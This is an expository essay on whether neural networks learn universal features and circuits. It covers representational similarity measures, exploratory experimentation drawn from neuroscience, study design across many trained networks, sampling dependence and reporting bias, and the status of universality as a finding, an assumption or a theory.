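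They illustrate the reason with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because with a fixed k, a larger collection brings the boundary of each neighbourhood closer to the input. Koepke and colleagues' own results support this. When they set k to 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. But scale can't explain all of the fall, because pairs of models from the same modality kept their agreement in larger collections. Vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories but differ in how they arrange the items within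 them. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is also agreement on broad categories.

They also found that the trend with language ability levels off for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think the captions are partly responsible. Across 21 language models, they correlated overlap with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. With only 21 models, part of the gap could be chance. The choice of test also matters, because overlap did not correlate significantly with performance on mathematical problems, unlike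 in Huh and colleagues' earlier results.

Herbst and colleagues' results are useful for judging how large these scores are. On the Wikipedia data, the overlap was 0.54 between two vision models, about 0.5 between two language models, and 0.14 between a vision model and a language model. Better captions raised the last figure above 0.3. That is higher than the overlap between the image and text sides of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, but still well below the overlap between two vision models or two language models.

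### What similar layers imply about features and circuits

If two layers had a CKA of exactly 1, one would be a rotated and possibly rescaled copy of the other, as with layers A and B. Every direction in the first would have a counterpart in the second with proportional activations, so the networks would share all their features in the sense of directions, even if they had no units in common. The vision and language models in these studies are much less alike than that. Herbst and colleagues captured most of the agreement with about 100 dimensions of language-model layers that have between 1,536 and 5,120, so most of each layer may contribute little to it.

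Neighbour overlap supports weaker conclusions because different features can produce the same neighbours. One model might place horses near cats because both have fur, and another because both have four legs. Low overlap doesn't show that features differ either, since layers A and C have the same two features and an overlap of 0.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) identifies an extra assumption needed to infer shared features from similar layers. Methods for aligning whole layers typically assume that models recover the same hidden causes of their data, up to changes such as rotation. Methods that learn a dictionary of features, such as sparse autoencoders, also assume that only a few of these causes are active at a time. A high similarity score doesn't test this second assumption, and without it there is no basis for choosing one set of directions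 as the features the models share.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures based on covariance can't settle what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs when a horse is present, but also when a cow is present on a dark night, its correlations alone don't show whether it represents horses and is sometimes wrong, or represents horses-or-cows-at-night. Two models could agree perfectly on a set of photographs, and this question would still be open for both. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may need to take into account how models use their representations in tasks.

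Similar layers are even weaker evidence for shared circuits, because neither CKA nor neighbour overlap measures the weights. Two networks can reach the same arrangement of inputs by different steps. They can also start from nearly the same arrangement and use it differently, as the two transformers that learned modular addition seem to do.

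## How does comparing networks work as exploration?

Whether two networks match can depend on whether researchers compare single units, dictionary features or whole layers. This makes comparison an awkward test of the universality hypothesis, which doesn't specify what kind of match it predicts. But scientists also experiment to explore, varying conditions to find out what regularities exist and what concepts would describe them. Much of the work on comparing networks makes more sense as this kind of exploration than as a test of the hypothesis.

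### Experiments without a hypothesis to test

Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, named this practice exploratory experimentation. Scientists typically use it when they have no theory of a field, or even lack the concepts to formulate one. It still follows a method, which Haueis (2022) describes in *Exploratory Concept Formation and Tool Development in Neuroscience*. Researchers vary many conditions and separate those that are indispensable for an effect from those that only modify it. They then state stable rules that link conditions to effects and look for concepts that express the rules.

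Exploration can also combine several techniques. Burian's *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* describes how the Belgian biologist Jean Brachet began tracing RNA and DNA in embryos in 1927, when most biologists considered RNA a plant substance and DNA an animal one. Brachet used whatever methods became available, including radioactive tracers and an enzyme that attacks RNA but not DNA. He found that RNA decreased in early embryos as DNA increased, but this pattern alone didn't show why. He first supposed that cells make DNA from RNA. By 1952 he had strong evidence that RNA had another role in cells, which need plenty of it to make protein.

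Franklin (2005) argues in *Exploratory Experiments* that when an instrument can measure many things at once, exploring may be more efficient than testing one hypothesis at a time. Neural networks are an extreme case, since researchers can record every unit's activation on every input.

### What excites a frog's optic nerve

Haueis's main example is a 1959 study of the frog's optic nerve by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues. Earlier researchers had tested visual cells with small spots of light, on the assumption that the cells respond to changes in brightness at single points. Lettvin's group thought this assumption might mislead them, so they showed frogs as wide a range of things as they could, including food, threats and geometrical shapes, both still and moving. They placed electrodes in single nerve fibres and used a magnet to move a black disc and other objects around an aluminium hemisphere.

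Lettvin's group varied the objects' size, shape, speed and path, as well as the lighting. One kind of fibre responded only to convex shapes. Size affected the response but wasn't essential, since objects smaller than one degree of the visual field still excited these fibres in some contexts. Roughly, when a convex object enters a fibre's part of the visual field, the fibre fires for as long as the object stays there. The existing categories sorted cells by whether they respond to light going on, going off or both. This behaviour fit none of them, so the group introduced a new category, the convexity detector.

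They then tested whether the concept was useful for describing normal vision. The fibres fired strongly when the group moved a fly-sized object in front of a photograph of the frog's habitat, but did not fire when the photograph itself moved. The group inferred that the fibres help frogs catch prey, and convexity detectors became known as bug detectors.

New tools helped researchers identify which fibres these were. Electron microscopy revealed about thirty times as many fibres in the optic nerve as they had previously counted, including a type of thin fibre that nobody had described. Improved electrodes let them record the fibres' responses. Haueis concludes that forming a concept takes three steps: defining it through experimental conditions, showing that it matters outside those conditions, and using tools to establish what it refers to.

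Horace Barlow had already written about "fly detectors" in 1953, but he used spots of light on retinas removed from frogs and identified the wrong property. The similar names made it hard to see that the two concepts described different things.

All of this relied on theory. Lettvin's group took for granted what nerve fibres and electrical impulses are. Haueis argues that theories can justify using a technique in an exploratory experiment even though the experiment doesn't test them. Theories of the system under study can also guide exploration. For example, doctors who stimulate a brain region linked to depression may vary the strength without predicting which will work best. Researchers comparing networks rely on the mathematics of reordering units, without testing it, to justify searching a whole layer for a match.

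### From frogs to networks

Researchers can vary a network's input to find out what a unit responds to, as Olah and colleagues did with their drawings of curves. They can also vary the network itself to find out which conditions a unit or circuit depends on. Gurnee and colleagues list many variations besides seed, size and architecture, such as the order of the training data, the loss function and the method of adjusting weights. Anything that stays the same under these variations may be a regularity.

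Induction heads illustrate the same steps as the frog study:

| Step | Frog's optic nerve | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Vary many conditions | Size, shape, speed and path of objects | Number of layers, model size, architecture and time in training |
| Separate indispensable conditions from modifying ones | Convexity is indispensable, while size modifies the response | A second layer is indispensable in the standard architecture, but a modified architecture that Olsson and colleagues tried makes the heads possible at any depth |
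| State a stable rule | The fibre fires while a convex object is in its part of the visual field | Standard models with more than one layer form the heads during a short period early in training |
| Form a concept | Convexity detector | Induction head |

The last step was different in transformers, because researchers already had the concept from two-layer models and redefined it by behaviour so they could apply it to larger models.

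The concept of a "universal neuron" comes directly from comparing networks. Gurnee and colleagues define it by an excess correlation above 0.5 across seeds. Researchers can use this definition to find such neurons, but their function, in Haueis's terms, remains mostly open. Ablation does show that these neurons matter for predictions. Haueis describes a similar problem with the "default mode network", a set of brain areas that researchers have detected in many tasks and disorders without agreeing on a function that would explain this.

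The idea of a "family" of curve detectors came from a single network, where researchers noticed that different units respond to the same shape at different orientations. Only then did they look for families in other networks. The concept applies to other networks because it is defined by how units respond, not by which units they are. The concept of a "previous-token head" also applies to other networks, but only to those with attention heads, and it describes where a head attends, not what the head contributes to predictions.

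### Finding units worth studying

GPT-2 medium has far too many neurons to inspect by hand, and most seem to respond to several things. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared models trained from different random seeds to choose which neurons to inspect. They suspected that neurons that recur across seeds were more likely to respond to only one thing. This is plausible because the particular mix of unrelated properties a neuron responds to probably depends on chance in one training run.

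While inspecting these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues came across one that seemed to respond only to whether the previous token contained a comma. Their automatic tests for individual words covered only the current token, so they shifted the labels by one position and ran the tests again. This revealed many more neurons that respond to the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that universality is an effective way to find interpretable parts of a model. Most of the neurons that passed their filter do have clear interpretations, but they grouped only those neurons into families. A fairer test would have people rate the interpretability of equal samples of neurons that passed and neurons that failed, without knowing which were which.

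Other signs, such as large weights, can point to interesting neurons. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one in the last layer that had some of the largest weights but barely changed the relative scores of possible next tokens. When they raised its activation, the model's predictions became less certain overall, while the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. They then found a clearer example in GPT-2 small, and a neuron with the opposite effect.

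### Finding the level at which networks agree

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which networks can be alike. Two networks may give the same outputs, follow the same steps, represent the same information, or contain components that do the same specialised jobs.

Hu and colleagues argue that when results match at one level of description but not another, researchers can learn which level to use. One of their principles is to look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the parts the analysis started with. For example, Tigges and colleagues found that the heads in a circuit changed during training but its steps did not, which suggested describing the circuit by its steps. Hu and colleagues draw the same lesson from sparse autoencoders whose features vary between seeds while the regions those features occupy recur.

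Neuroscientists have faced similar choices. In the prefrontal cortex, they could still read information about a task from the activity of many cells after excluding the cells that were individually selective for it. They would have missed this if they had looked only at the selective cells. But the search doesn't always lead to a more abstract description. Hu and colleagues note that it may support the original level, or show that several levels capture different parts of a mechanism.

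Agreement between networks isn't enough to choose a description, because a vague enough description fits any two networks that do the same task. For example, "both compute the right answer" is true of every accurate network but doesn't explain how any of them works. It is better to look for the most detailed description that the networks share and check that it excludes networks that work differently, as Sun and Toneva did with their sorting and counting networks.

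### Finding differences to explain

A failure to match can be as useful as a match. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has a much larger share of universal neurons than the other models they tested, and also more neurons with weights similar to each other. The two differences may be related, since several near-copies of one neuron would all count as universal if a model trained from another seed had a good match for them.

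This doesn't explain why a model would have near-copies at all. One reason may be weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights. A single weight of 2 adds 4 to the penalty, while two weights of 1 have the same total effect and add only 2, so training may favour spreading a job over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that the copies may be left over from earlier in training, may average out one another's errors, or may agree on common features but respond to different rare ones. They found very few exact duplicates, which they take as support for the last two explanations.

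Another puzzle is why the previous-token heads that Trott studied formed in different layers for different seeds. He suggests that training may have more than one stable outcome. Researchers could test this by training models with many more seeds and looking for a difference early in training that predicts the layer where the heads form.

Some apparent differences between networks come from the tool used to compare them, as with the errors crosscoders make. It therefore makes sense to repeat a comparison with a second method before trying to explain a mismatch.

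### A study of 45 networks

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. An exploratory study could vary all three systematically. Suppose researchers want to know what makes curve detectors form. They could train a convolutional network, a vision transformer (which divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine them) and a fully connected network on each of three image collections, showing everyday objects, indoor scenes and satellite views. Training each of the nine combinations from five seeds gives 45 networks.

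All the networks learn to fill in hidden parts of images, so the task doesn't change with the data. The researchers then show every network the same artificial curves and apply the same criterion for a curve detector. Different patterns of recurrence would suggest different causes:

| Networks with curve detectors | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| All 45 | Something they share, such as the task or shapes common to all three collections | Apply the same criterion to untrained networks |
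| All 15 with one architecture, and no others | The architecture | Search the other architectures for directions as well as single units |
| All 15 trained on one collection, and no others | The images | Retrain on altered images with fewer curves |
| All 5 of one combination, and no others | The architecture and images acting together | Train more seeds of that combination |
| About 3 of every 5, whatever the combination | Chance differences between training runs | Look for something else that does the same job in the remaining networks |
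| Only 1 | An accident of training or a false match | Repeat the test on new drawings |

Real results would probably be less tidy. If curve detectors formed in half of all training runs regardless of architecture and images, the chance of finding them in all five seeds of a given combination would be 1 in 32. But across nine combinations, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 25 per cent. A researcher who had trained only that combination might conclude that curve detectors always form.

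Detection errors also matter. If all 45 networks have a curve detector but the test misses 10 per cent of them on average, the chance of finding all 45 is below 1 per cent. A result of 40 out of 45 could therefore mean that five networks lack curve detectors or that the test missed five of them. Running the test several times on the same network with different drawings would help distinguish these cases.

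The same networks could also show how much each kind of variation matters. They form 990 pairs:

- 90 pairs differ only in seed.
- 225 differ in architecture but not in images.
- 225 differ in images but not in architecture.
- 450 differ in both.

The 90 pairs provide a baseline. If their similarity averages 0.80, while pairs with different architectures average 0.78 and pairs with different images average 0.55, then the images affect similarity much more than the architecture does. However, the 990 scores aren't independent evidence, because each network belongs to 44 pairs.

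The 45 networks cover only three architectures, so the sample for claims about architecture in general is also three. More seeds would make the results for those three more precise but wouldn't show what happens in a fourth. Trott points out that the models available to researchers are not a representative sample, because developers mostly build them for particular research or commercial purposes. He compares this to cognitive science, where studies have relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Training 45 small networks avoids some of that bias, but the choice of architectures and images can introduce other biases.

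### Individual models or general laws?

One objection to comparing networks is that interpretability should describe individual models rather than seek general laws. People use particular models, and checking one for a dangerous flaw requires facts about that model. Trott discusses this objection using psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes individual cases, and nomothetic research, which looks for claims that hold across them.

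He replies that the field is searching for universal circuits, and that interpretability would be much more tractable if findings carried over from one model to another. The first point describes what researchers do, but a critic could answer that they should do something else. The second gives them a reason to look for general findings, but not a reason to expect them.

Automation strengthens the objection, because if software could quickly map the circuits of any new model, researchers would have less need to predict them. Trott replies that they would still need a vocabulary for describing how the maps resemble and differ from each other. He also considers a theory of generalisability a sign of progress in itself, because it would define what makes two models alike.

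This seems right if the aim is to understand neural networks as a class. General findings are less useful to someone responsible for a single model. Finding the same circuit in 44 networks is a good reason to look for it in the 45th, but doesn't show that it is there. But researchers who study only one model can't tell which of its properties are accidents of its random seed. Burian's approach to the history of science suggests how the two kinds of research can support each other. He recommends studying each case closely in its own context, then grouping cases to follow a problem over time or to compare different approaches to it. Detailed studies of individual models could be grouped in much the same way if researchers record how each model was built and use comparable measurements.

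### When to stop exploring

When researchers search a network for units that recur in other networks, some of the recurrences they find will probably be due to luck. Suppose a network has 10,000 units, each with a 30 per cent chance of having a match in any other network. If researchers compare it with four other networks, about 81 units will have matches in all four, since 10,000 × 0.3⁴ = 81. These units look universal, but only about 24 of them would have a match in a new network.

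Real units aren't all equally likely to recur, so the drop may be smaller. For the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues classified as universal, the best correlation in the most similar seed was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar seed. This suggests that most of these neurons didn't need one lucky match to pass. But the study used the same seeds to select the neurons and to measure how well they matched, so an unbiased estimate would require new seeds.

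Exploration should therefore end with a specific claim and a test on networks not used in the search. In the study of 45 networks, researchers could explore three seeds of each combination (27 networks) and set aside the other two (18 networks) for confirmation. Before examining the second group, they would fix the definition of a curve detector, the drawings, the threshold and the result that would count against the claim. This would test whether the finding holds for new seeds. Testing a claim about new architectures would require a stricter split that sets aside all 15 networks of one architecture.

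*Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate* argues that most reported experiments are not ready for replication, because researchers don't yet know the conditions under which a repeat would give an interpretable result. It recommends first developing more precise theory or exploring systematically. For example, if researchers haven't settled whether a curve detector must be a single unit, a failure to find one in a new network would be hard to interpret.

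Gurnee and colleagues moved towards confirmation when they checked whether the shift from prediction to suppression neurons in GPT-2 medium also occurs in Pythia models. GPT-2, unlike Pythia, uses the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to score possible next tokens, which might have produced the pattern. Because the researchers were looking for a specific pattern and testing a specific alternative explanation, they would have learned something from a different result in Pythia too.

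## Does the hypothesis influence which results are found and reported?

Expecting networks to share features can affect which features researchers look for, which models they compare and which results they publish, even when they are honest. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that theory enters interpretability research at every stage, including the choice of models, and that researchers' aims affect which results they find interesting. Many researchers want to make AI systems safer, and findings that carry over to new models are more useful for that.

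### Looking for features that already have names

Researchers often start with a feature they know from one network and look for it in others, as Olah and colleagues did with curve detectors. This method misses features that only the other networks have. Suppose two networks have 100 features each and share 20 of them. A researcher who has identified only those 20 in the first network will find all of them in the second and miss the 160 that the networks don't share.

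Where a search starts makes a large difference, and is one reason attention heads have looked more universal than neurons. But searching for a known feature can also make networks look less alike than they are, if the second network spreads the feature over several units.

The tools also add assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features lie along directions and are rarely active. A researcher who uses sparse autoencoders on two models will describe both in those terms, even if one is organised differently.

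Hu and colleagues observe that researchers tend to assume a phenomenon is organised at the level where their method gave promising results. In universality research, someone who finds no match between neurons can try dictionary features, then regions of activation space, then whole algorithms, and report the first level that matches. If each of five levels had an independent 10 per cent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match would be 41 per cent. Trying several levels is reasonable, but readers need to know which levels showed no match.

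### Comparing the easiest features

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott studied previous-token heads because they were well established, simple and likely to form even in small models. He argues that if findings generalise at all, they should do so in such an easy case. A failure there would have been very informative, but his success is weaker evidence because it doesn't show whether findings about more complex parts generalise too.

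Trott also suggests that researchers looking for general mechanisms should favour those whose function is closely tied to tokens and the training objective. This is a good way to find universal mechanisms, but it does not reliably show how common they are.

Even if researchers don't deliberately choose simple features, their sample will probably lean towards them. Researchers have to understand a feature in one network before they can recognise it in another, and simple features are easier to understand. Olah and colleagues raised this problem when they asked whether the features they had compared were "the exception or the rule".

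### Models that are not independent cases

Anthropologists met a similar problem in the late 1880s. Edward Tylor had compared customs of marriage and descent in about 350 cultures and took the patterns as evidence that societies develop in a general sequence. The statistician Francis Galton objected that cultures can also share a custom because they borrowed it from one another or inherited it from a common ancestor. If twenty neighbouring societies all took a custom from one source, they provide only one independent case of its invention. Researchers now call this Galton's problem, and *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes how biologists and linguists also faced it.

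AI models can also share an ancestor, because developers often build new models by training existing ones further. *PhyloLM* (2024) applied tools from genetics to language models and correctly reconstructed the family tree of five models from the Mistral family. If models with a shared ancestor have the same feature, they may have inherited it from the same earlier weights, which would not be evidence that separate training runs converge.

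Models with no common ancestor may still have learned from much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause, along with similar fine-tuning and architectures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same provider or with the same architecture. They were also more correlated between more accurate models, even after accounting for provider and architecture.

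These studies measured answers, not features or circuits. Shared training data may make the models alike, or capable models may converge for the kinds of reasons Huh and colleagues propose. Distinguishing these explanations would require capable models trained on substantially different data.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much dependence can matter. If n models fall into families of m, and ρ is the correlation between members of a family, the sample is worth about

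n / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent models. Twelve models in three families of four, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth only about 3.5.

Testing only closely related models is a problem when researchers use the results to support the broad claim that features recur "across models and tasks". It is less of a problem for narrower claims. Strong universality covers only models trained in similar ways, so it already assumes shared data, and several seeds of GPT-2 are a fair sample for a claim about GPT-2.

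Research also concentrates on a few models and datasets. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models. A language model extracted them from papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 papers, work on language models favoured the Llama, GPT and Mistral families, and work on vision mostly used the ImageNet and COCO image datasets. Most findings concerned one model and one dataset, so they are not evidence for or against recurrence. But the catalogue excludes models that researchers trained themselves, so it misses many comparisons between seeds.

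The sample also leans towards small models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of openly available transformers. In 2019–2020, publicly released models were about 2.7 times as large as the ones researchers studied, and in 2024 they were 10.3 times as large.

### Failed searches that nobody reports

When a researcher looks for a known feature in a new model and doesn't find it, the result is hard to publish. The model may lack the feature, or the search may have missed it. *Modelpedia* argues that the field recognises an observation only if it becomes a full paper, and that an observation reported in an appendix is effectively lost.

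A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose researchers look for 100 features in a second network and 20 of them recur. The share that appears universal in the literature depends on how often they report each outcome:

| Recurrences reported | Failures reported | Published recurrences | Published failures | Share that appears universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
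| 80% | 80% | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| 80% | 40% | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 64 | 6% |

In the third row, half of the published features appear universal, although the true share is one in five. Reporting recurrences four times as often as failures multiplies the apparent odds of universality by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. The size of this distortion depends only on the ratio of the two reporting rates.

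The biases can also compound. Suppose researchers look for only the 30 simplest features, of which 15 recur. At the reporting rates from the third row, they would publish 12 recurrences and 3 failures, so 80 per cent of the published features would appear universal.

### How strong is the evidence of selective reporting?

Nobody seems to have measured selective reporting in universality research, so the evidence comes from other fields. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim studied papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. They also reviewed 82 articles that compared machine learning with standard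 numerical methods. According to the summary in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 93 per cent of these articles claimed that machine learning did better, but 79 per cent of those claims relied on weak baselines. Comparing two networks without a null baseline has a similar flaw to using a weak baseline.

Psychology offers a more controlled comparison. In a Registered Report, a journal commits to publishing a study whatever the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites work by Scheel and colleagues in which 96 per cent of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44 per cent of 71 Registered Reports. If selective reporting explained the whole gap, positive results would have been about 30 times as likely to be reported as negative ones. That estimate is probably too high, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

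It is unclear how far these figures apply to comparisons of networks. Papers on fluid flow mostly promote a method, as does much interpretability research. *Position* (2026), which argues for more work on the field's foundations, found that 77 per cent of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 proposed new methods. A new method for finding shared features looks better if it finds many of them, but researchers who only want to measure how much two networks have in common have less to gain from a high number.

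Researchers also publish failures to find universality. Chughtai and colleagues rejected strong universality, and Paulo and Belrose reported in their title that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Once researchers expect universality, they may find a clear counterexample more newsworthy than another confirmation. If this preference dominated, the literature would look more like the last row of the table and understate how much networks share.

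This defence works better for some failures than for others. A paper showing that large language models lack induction heads would attract attention, but few people would read one about an obscure neuron with no counterpart in other networks. Selective reporting is also a bigger problem for studies of individual features than for those that count every neuron in a model, because a full count already includes the failures. Bias is therefore plausible, especially for individual features, but its size is unknown, and it could even run in the opposite direction.

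### Remedies and what they cost

Reporting the full distribution of matches takes almost no extra work, because a study that searches for best matches has already computed the distribution. It also makes results less dependent on the choice of threshold, which greatly affects how many neurons in GPT-2 small count as universal. The main drawback is that a distribution is harder to summarise in an abstract than a single number.

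Researchers can also name the features and fix the matching threshold before they look at the second network. This requires no extra computing, but they may be stuck with a poor threshold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which calls for stricter statistics in the field, makes the less demanding recommendation that researchers disclose when their method considers only a short list of possible explanations, so that readers treat the list as an assumption and not a finding. The paper exempts exploratory work from its framework, which seems right because researchers can't name in advance the features they hope to discover.

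Researchers could estimate how many features fail to recur by drawing a random sample from one network, including features they don't understand, and reporting the result for each. A sample of 100 would be enough for a rough estimate. If 20 recurred, the true share that recur would probably be between 13 and 29 per cent. Most of the work would be examining the doubtful cases by hand. A long list of failures might also be hard to publish. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) proposes that reviewers judge papers without seeing the results, but concedes that there are too few good reviewers to do this for every paper.

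Untrained networks make useful controls because they show how much similarity comes from the inputs or the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of comparisons, found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper gives a similar example using a language model with random weights. A simple classifier could use the model's activations to predict, to some extent, whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative.

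Several such controls take little compute. Randomly rotating a layer's activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did, or shuffling the inputs requires at most one run of the model. With B random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to get below the usual 0.05 threshold. Controls for sparse autoencoders take much more compute, because researchers have to train a new autoencoder on each random network. Untrained controls also can't solve Galton's problem, since they don't show whether two trained models are alike because they learned from the same data.

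That requires models with different training data. Anthropologists, biologists and linguists first responded to Galton's problem by choosing cases that were as unrelated as possible. Interpretability researchers could likewise take one model from each family, though this would give them a smaller sample. But models from different families may still share much of their training text, and developers rarely release versions of a model trained from different random seeds. Trott recommends Pythia and OLMo 2 for now and expects that a better collection would require institutions to coordinate on a large scale. Individual groups could train small models on deliberately different data, but the results might not hold for the much larger models that people use.

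## Is universality a finding, a working assumption or a hidden theory?

Bias in what researchers look for and publish matters most if universality is a finding, because a finding's reliability depends on the sample it came from. Researchers also use universality as a working assumption, which has to be useful but need not be true, and as a theory of why networks learn what they do, which has to make predictions that could fail. Because all three uses share the same word, readers can easily mistake support for one for support for another.

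### What a finding has to specify

In their glossary, Olah and colleagues define a universal feature as one that "reliably forms across different models and tasks". Testing whether a feature is universal requires deciding which models and tasks count, what makes two features the same, and how often is "reliably". Gurnee and colleagues specify these things in their result. They found that among GPT-2 medium models that differ only in seed, about 1.3 per cent of neurons have an excess correlation above 0.5. This claim is narrow, but another group could test it by repeating the study.

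A stronger claim of the same kind might be that at least 95 per cent of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet have units that respond to artificial curves in at least eight orientations and ignore straight lines. Suppose researchers draw networks at random from this population and find such units in every one. With four networks, they could rule out only rates below about 47 per cent, because at that rate all four would have the units about one time in 20. They would need 59 networks to rule out rates below 95 per cent. *Zoom In* shows curve detectors from four networks that were not chosen at random.

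The criterion for sameness also has to specify which of two meanings of "feature" it uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the part of the network that carries the information, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what the information is about. Two language models could both represent whether a text is in French, one with a single neuron and the other with a direction across hundreds of neurons. They would share the content but not the vehicle. Shared content is less surprising than a shared vehicle, since any model that predicts multilingual text well has to register which language the text is in.

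Even a well-specified finding could be true by coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, contrast the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the statement that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. The law also applies to gas that nobody has heated yet, but the baldness of the 1964 members is no reason to expect the next member to be bald. Curve detectors might recur because any network that learns from photographs needs them, or because developers keep reusing similar designs and datasets. Counting the networks that have curve detectors can't show which explanation is right, so predicting what a new kind of network will learn also requires a theory.

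### When the assumption pays off

A working assumption can be reasonable even if it is probably false. Suppose it takes 100 hours to work out a circuit from scratch, but only five to check whether a new network contains a known one. If the circuit recurs with probability p, checking first saves 100 × p hours of work on average, so it is worth the five hours whenever p is above 5 per cent. Looking for induction heads in each new language model easily meets this standard.

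The same arithmetic doesn't justify assuming that a circuit is present without checking. If a circuit recurs in 80 per cent of networks, that assumption will be wrong for about one network in five. How much this matters depends on the researcher's goal. In their earlier paper on explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while guarantees about its behaviour may require a much more precise one. An untested assumption about which circuits a model contains is a poor basis for such a guarantee.

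### Would interpretability be hopeless without universality?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* claims that without universality, efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure". The survey argues that if each network could develop its own procedure, finding circuits would be "combinatorially unsolvable". Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make much the same argument in similar words, so the two papers may not be independent. Their paper adds that if small networks can learn totally different circuits for one task, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for the same task at once.

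The combinatorial worry depends on whether researchers can study a network's parts separately. Suppose a behaviour takes ten steps and networks can carry out each step in three ways. There are then 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible circuits, but a researcher who can test one step at a time has only 30 options to test. If the steps are too entangled to test separately, the network will be hard to understand even if every other network is entangled in the same way. A model with several circuits for one task would also be harder to study, whether or not other models had the same circuits. The benefit of universality is that researchers would not have to start again with each network.

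That loss would be serious, but Olah and colleagues thought it "wouldn't be completely fatal" to circuits research. For example, researchers traced the curve circuit in InceptionV1 without first knowing whether other networks had it.

One common motivation for mechanistic interpretability assumes that networks vary. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers often justify looking inside models by arguing that many algorithms can solve the same task, so correct answers don't reveal which one a model uses. If every accurate network had to use the same algorithm, researchers could work it out once and would have less reason to examine the rest.

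Even if interpretability did depend on universality, that wouldn't be a reason to believe it. A prospector who can only dig ten metres down needs the gold to be within ten metres of the surface, but this need has no effect on where the gold is. Interpretability researchers would want their field to succeed whether or not networks share circuits, so their need for universality isn't evidence either way.

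There would be a better argument for universality if researchers could repeatedly use circuits found in one network to predict what they would find in others. Universality might then be the best explanation for their success. Explaining individual networks successfully would not support this argument, because it doesn't require the networks to have anything in common.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more careful with a similar premise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form is roughly that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of systems such as neural networks. They call its truth a "load-bearing question" for the field, but state that they offer no arguments for it and that a convincing case against it should lead researchers to consider changing direction. Interpretability also depends more on this premise than on universality, since progress would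 be slow but possible if every network were different but understandable, while universality would help little if the circuits all networks shared were incomprehensible.

### Do the data and task determine the solution?

As a theory, universality is the claim that networks end up alike because their data and task leave few good solutions. The best argument for it starts with the fact that the world has regularities. Training data inherit them, and a network can handle new inputs only if it captures some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a form of compression. For example, one can record how an ideal pendulum moves by storing an equation and the starting conditions instead of a long list of positions. They don't claim that each dataset has only one good compression, but the theory needs something close to that claim, because networks that compress the same data in very different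 ways could all generalise well.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out an explicit version of the theory in a 2021 essay. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the claim that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information. For example, the pressure and temperature of the gas in a balloon may affect things across the room, but the exact positions of its molecules make almost no difference. Wentworth proposes that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learning systems will come to use them too. If so, networks of different designs would learn the same features because those features are useful summaries of the world.

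This would explain why networks share some features and not others. When sparse autoencoders are trained with different seeds, the dictionary features that vary between them mostly respond to rare surface details of text, which is roughly where one would expect networks to differ. But this evidence supports the explanation only loosely, because the different seeds were used to train the autoencoders, not the language models.

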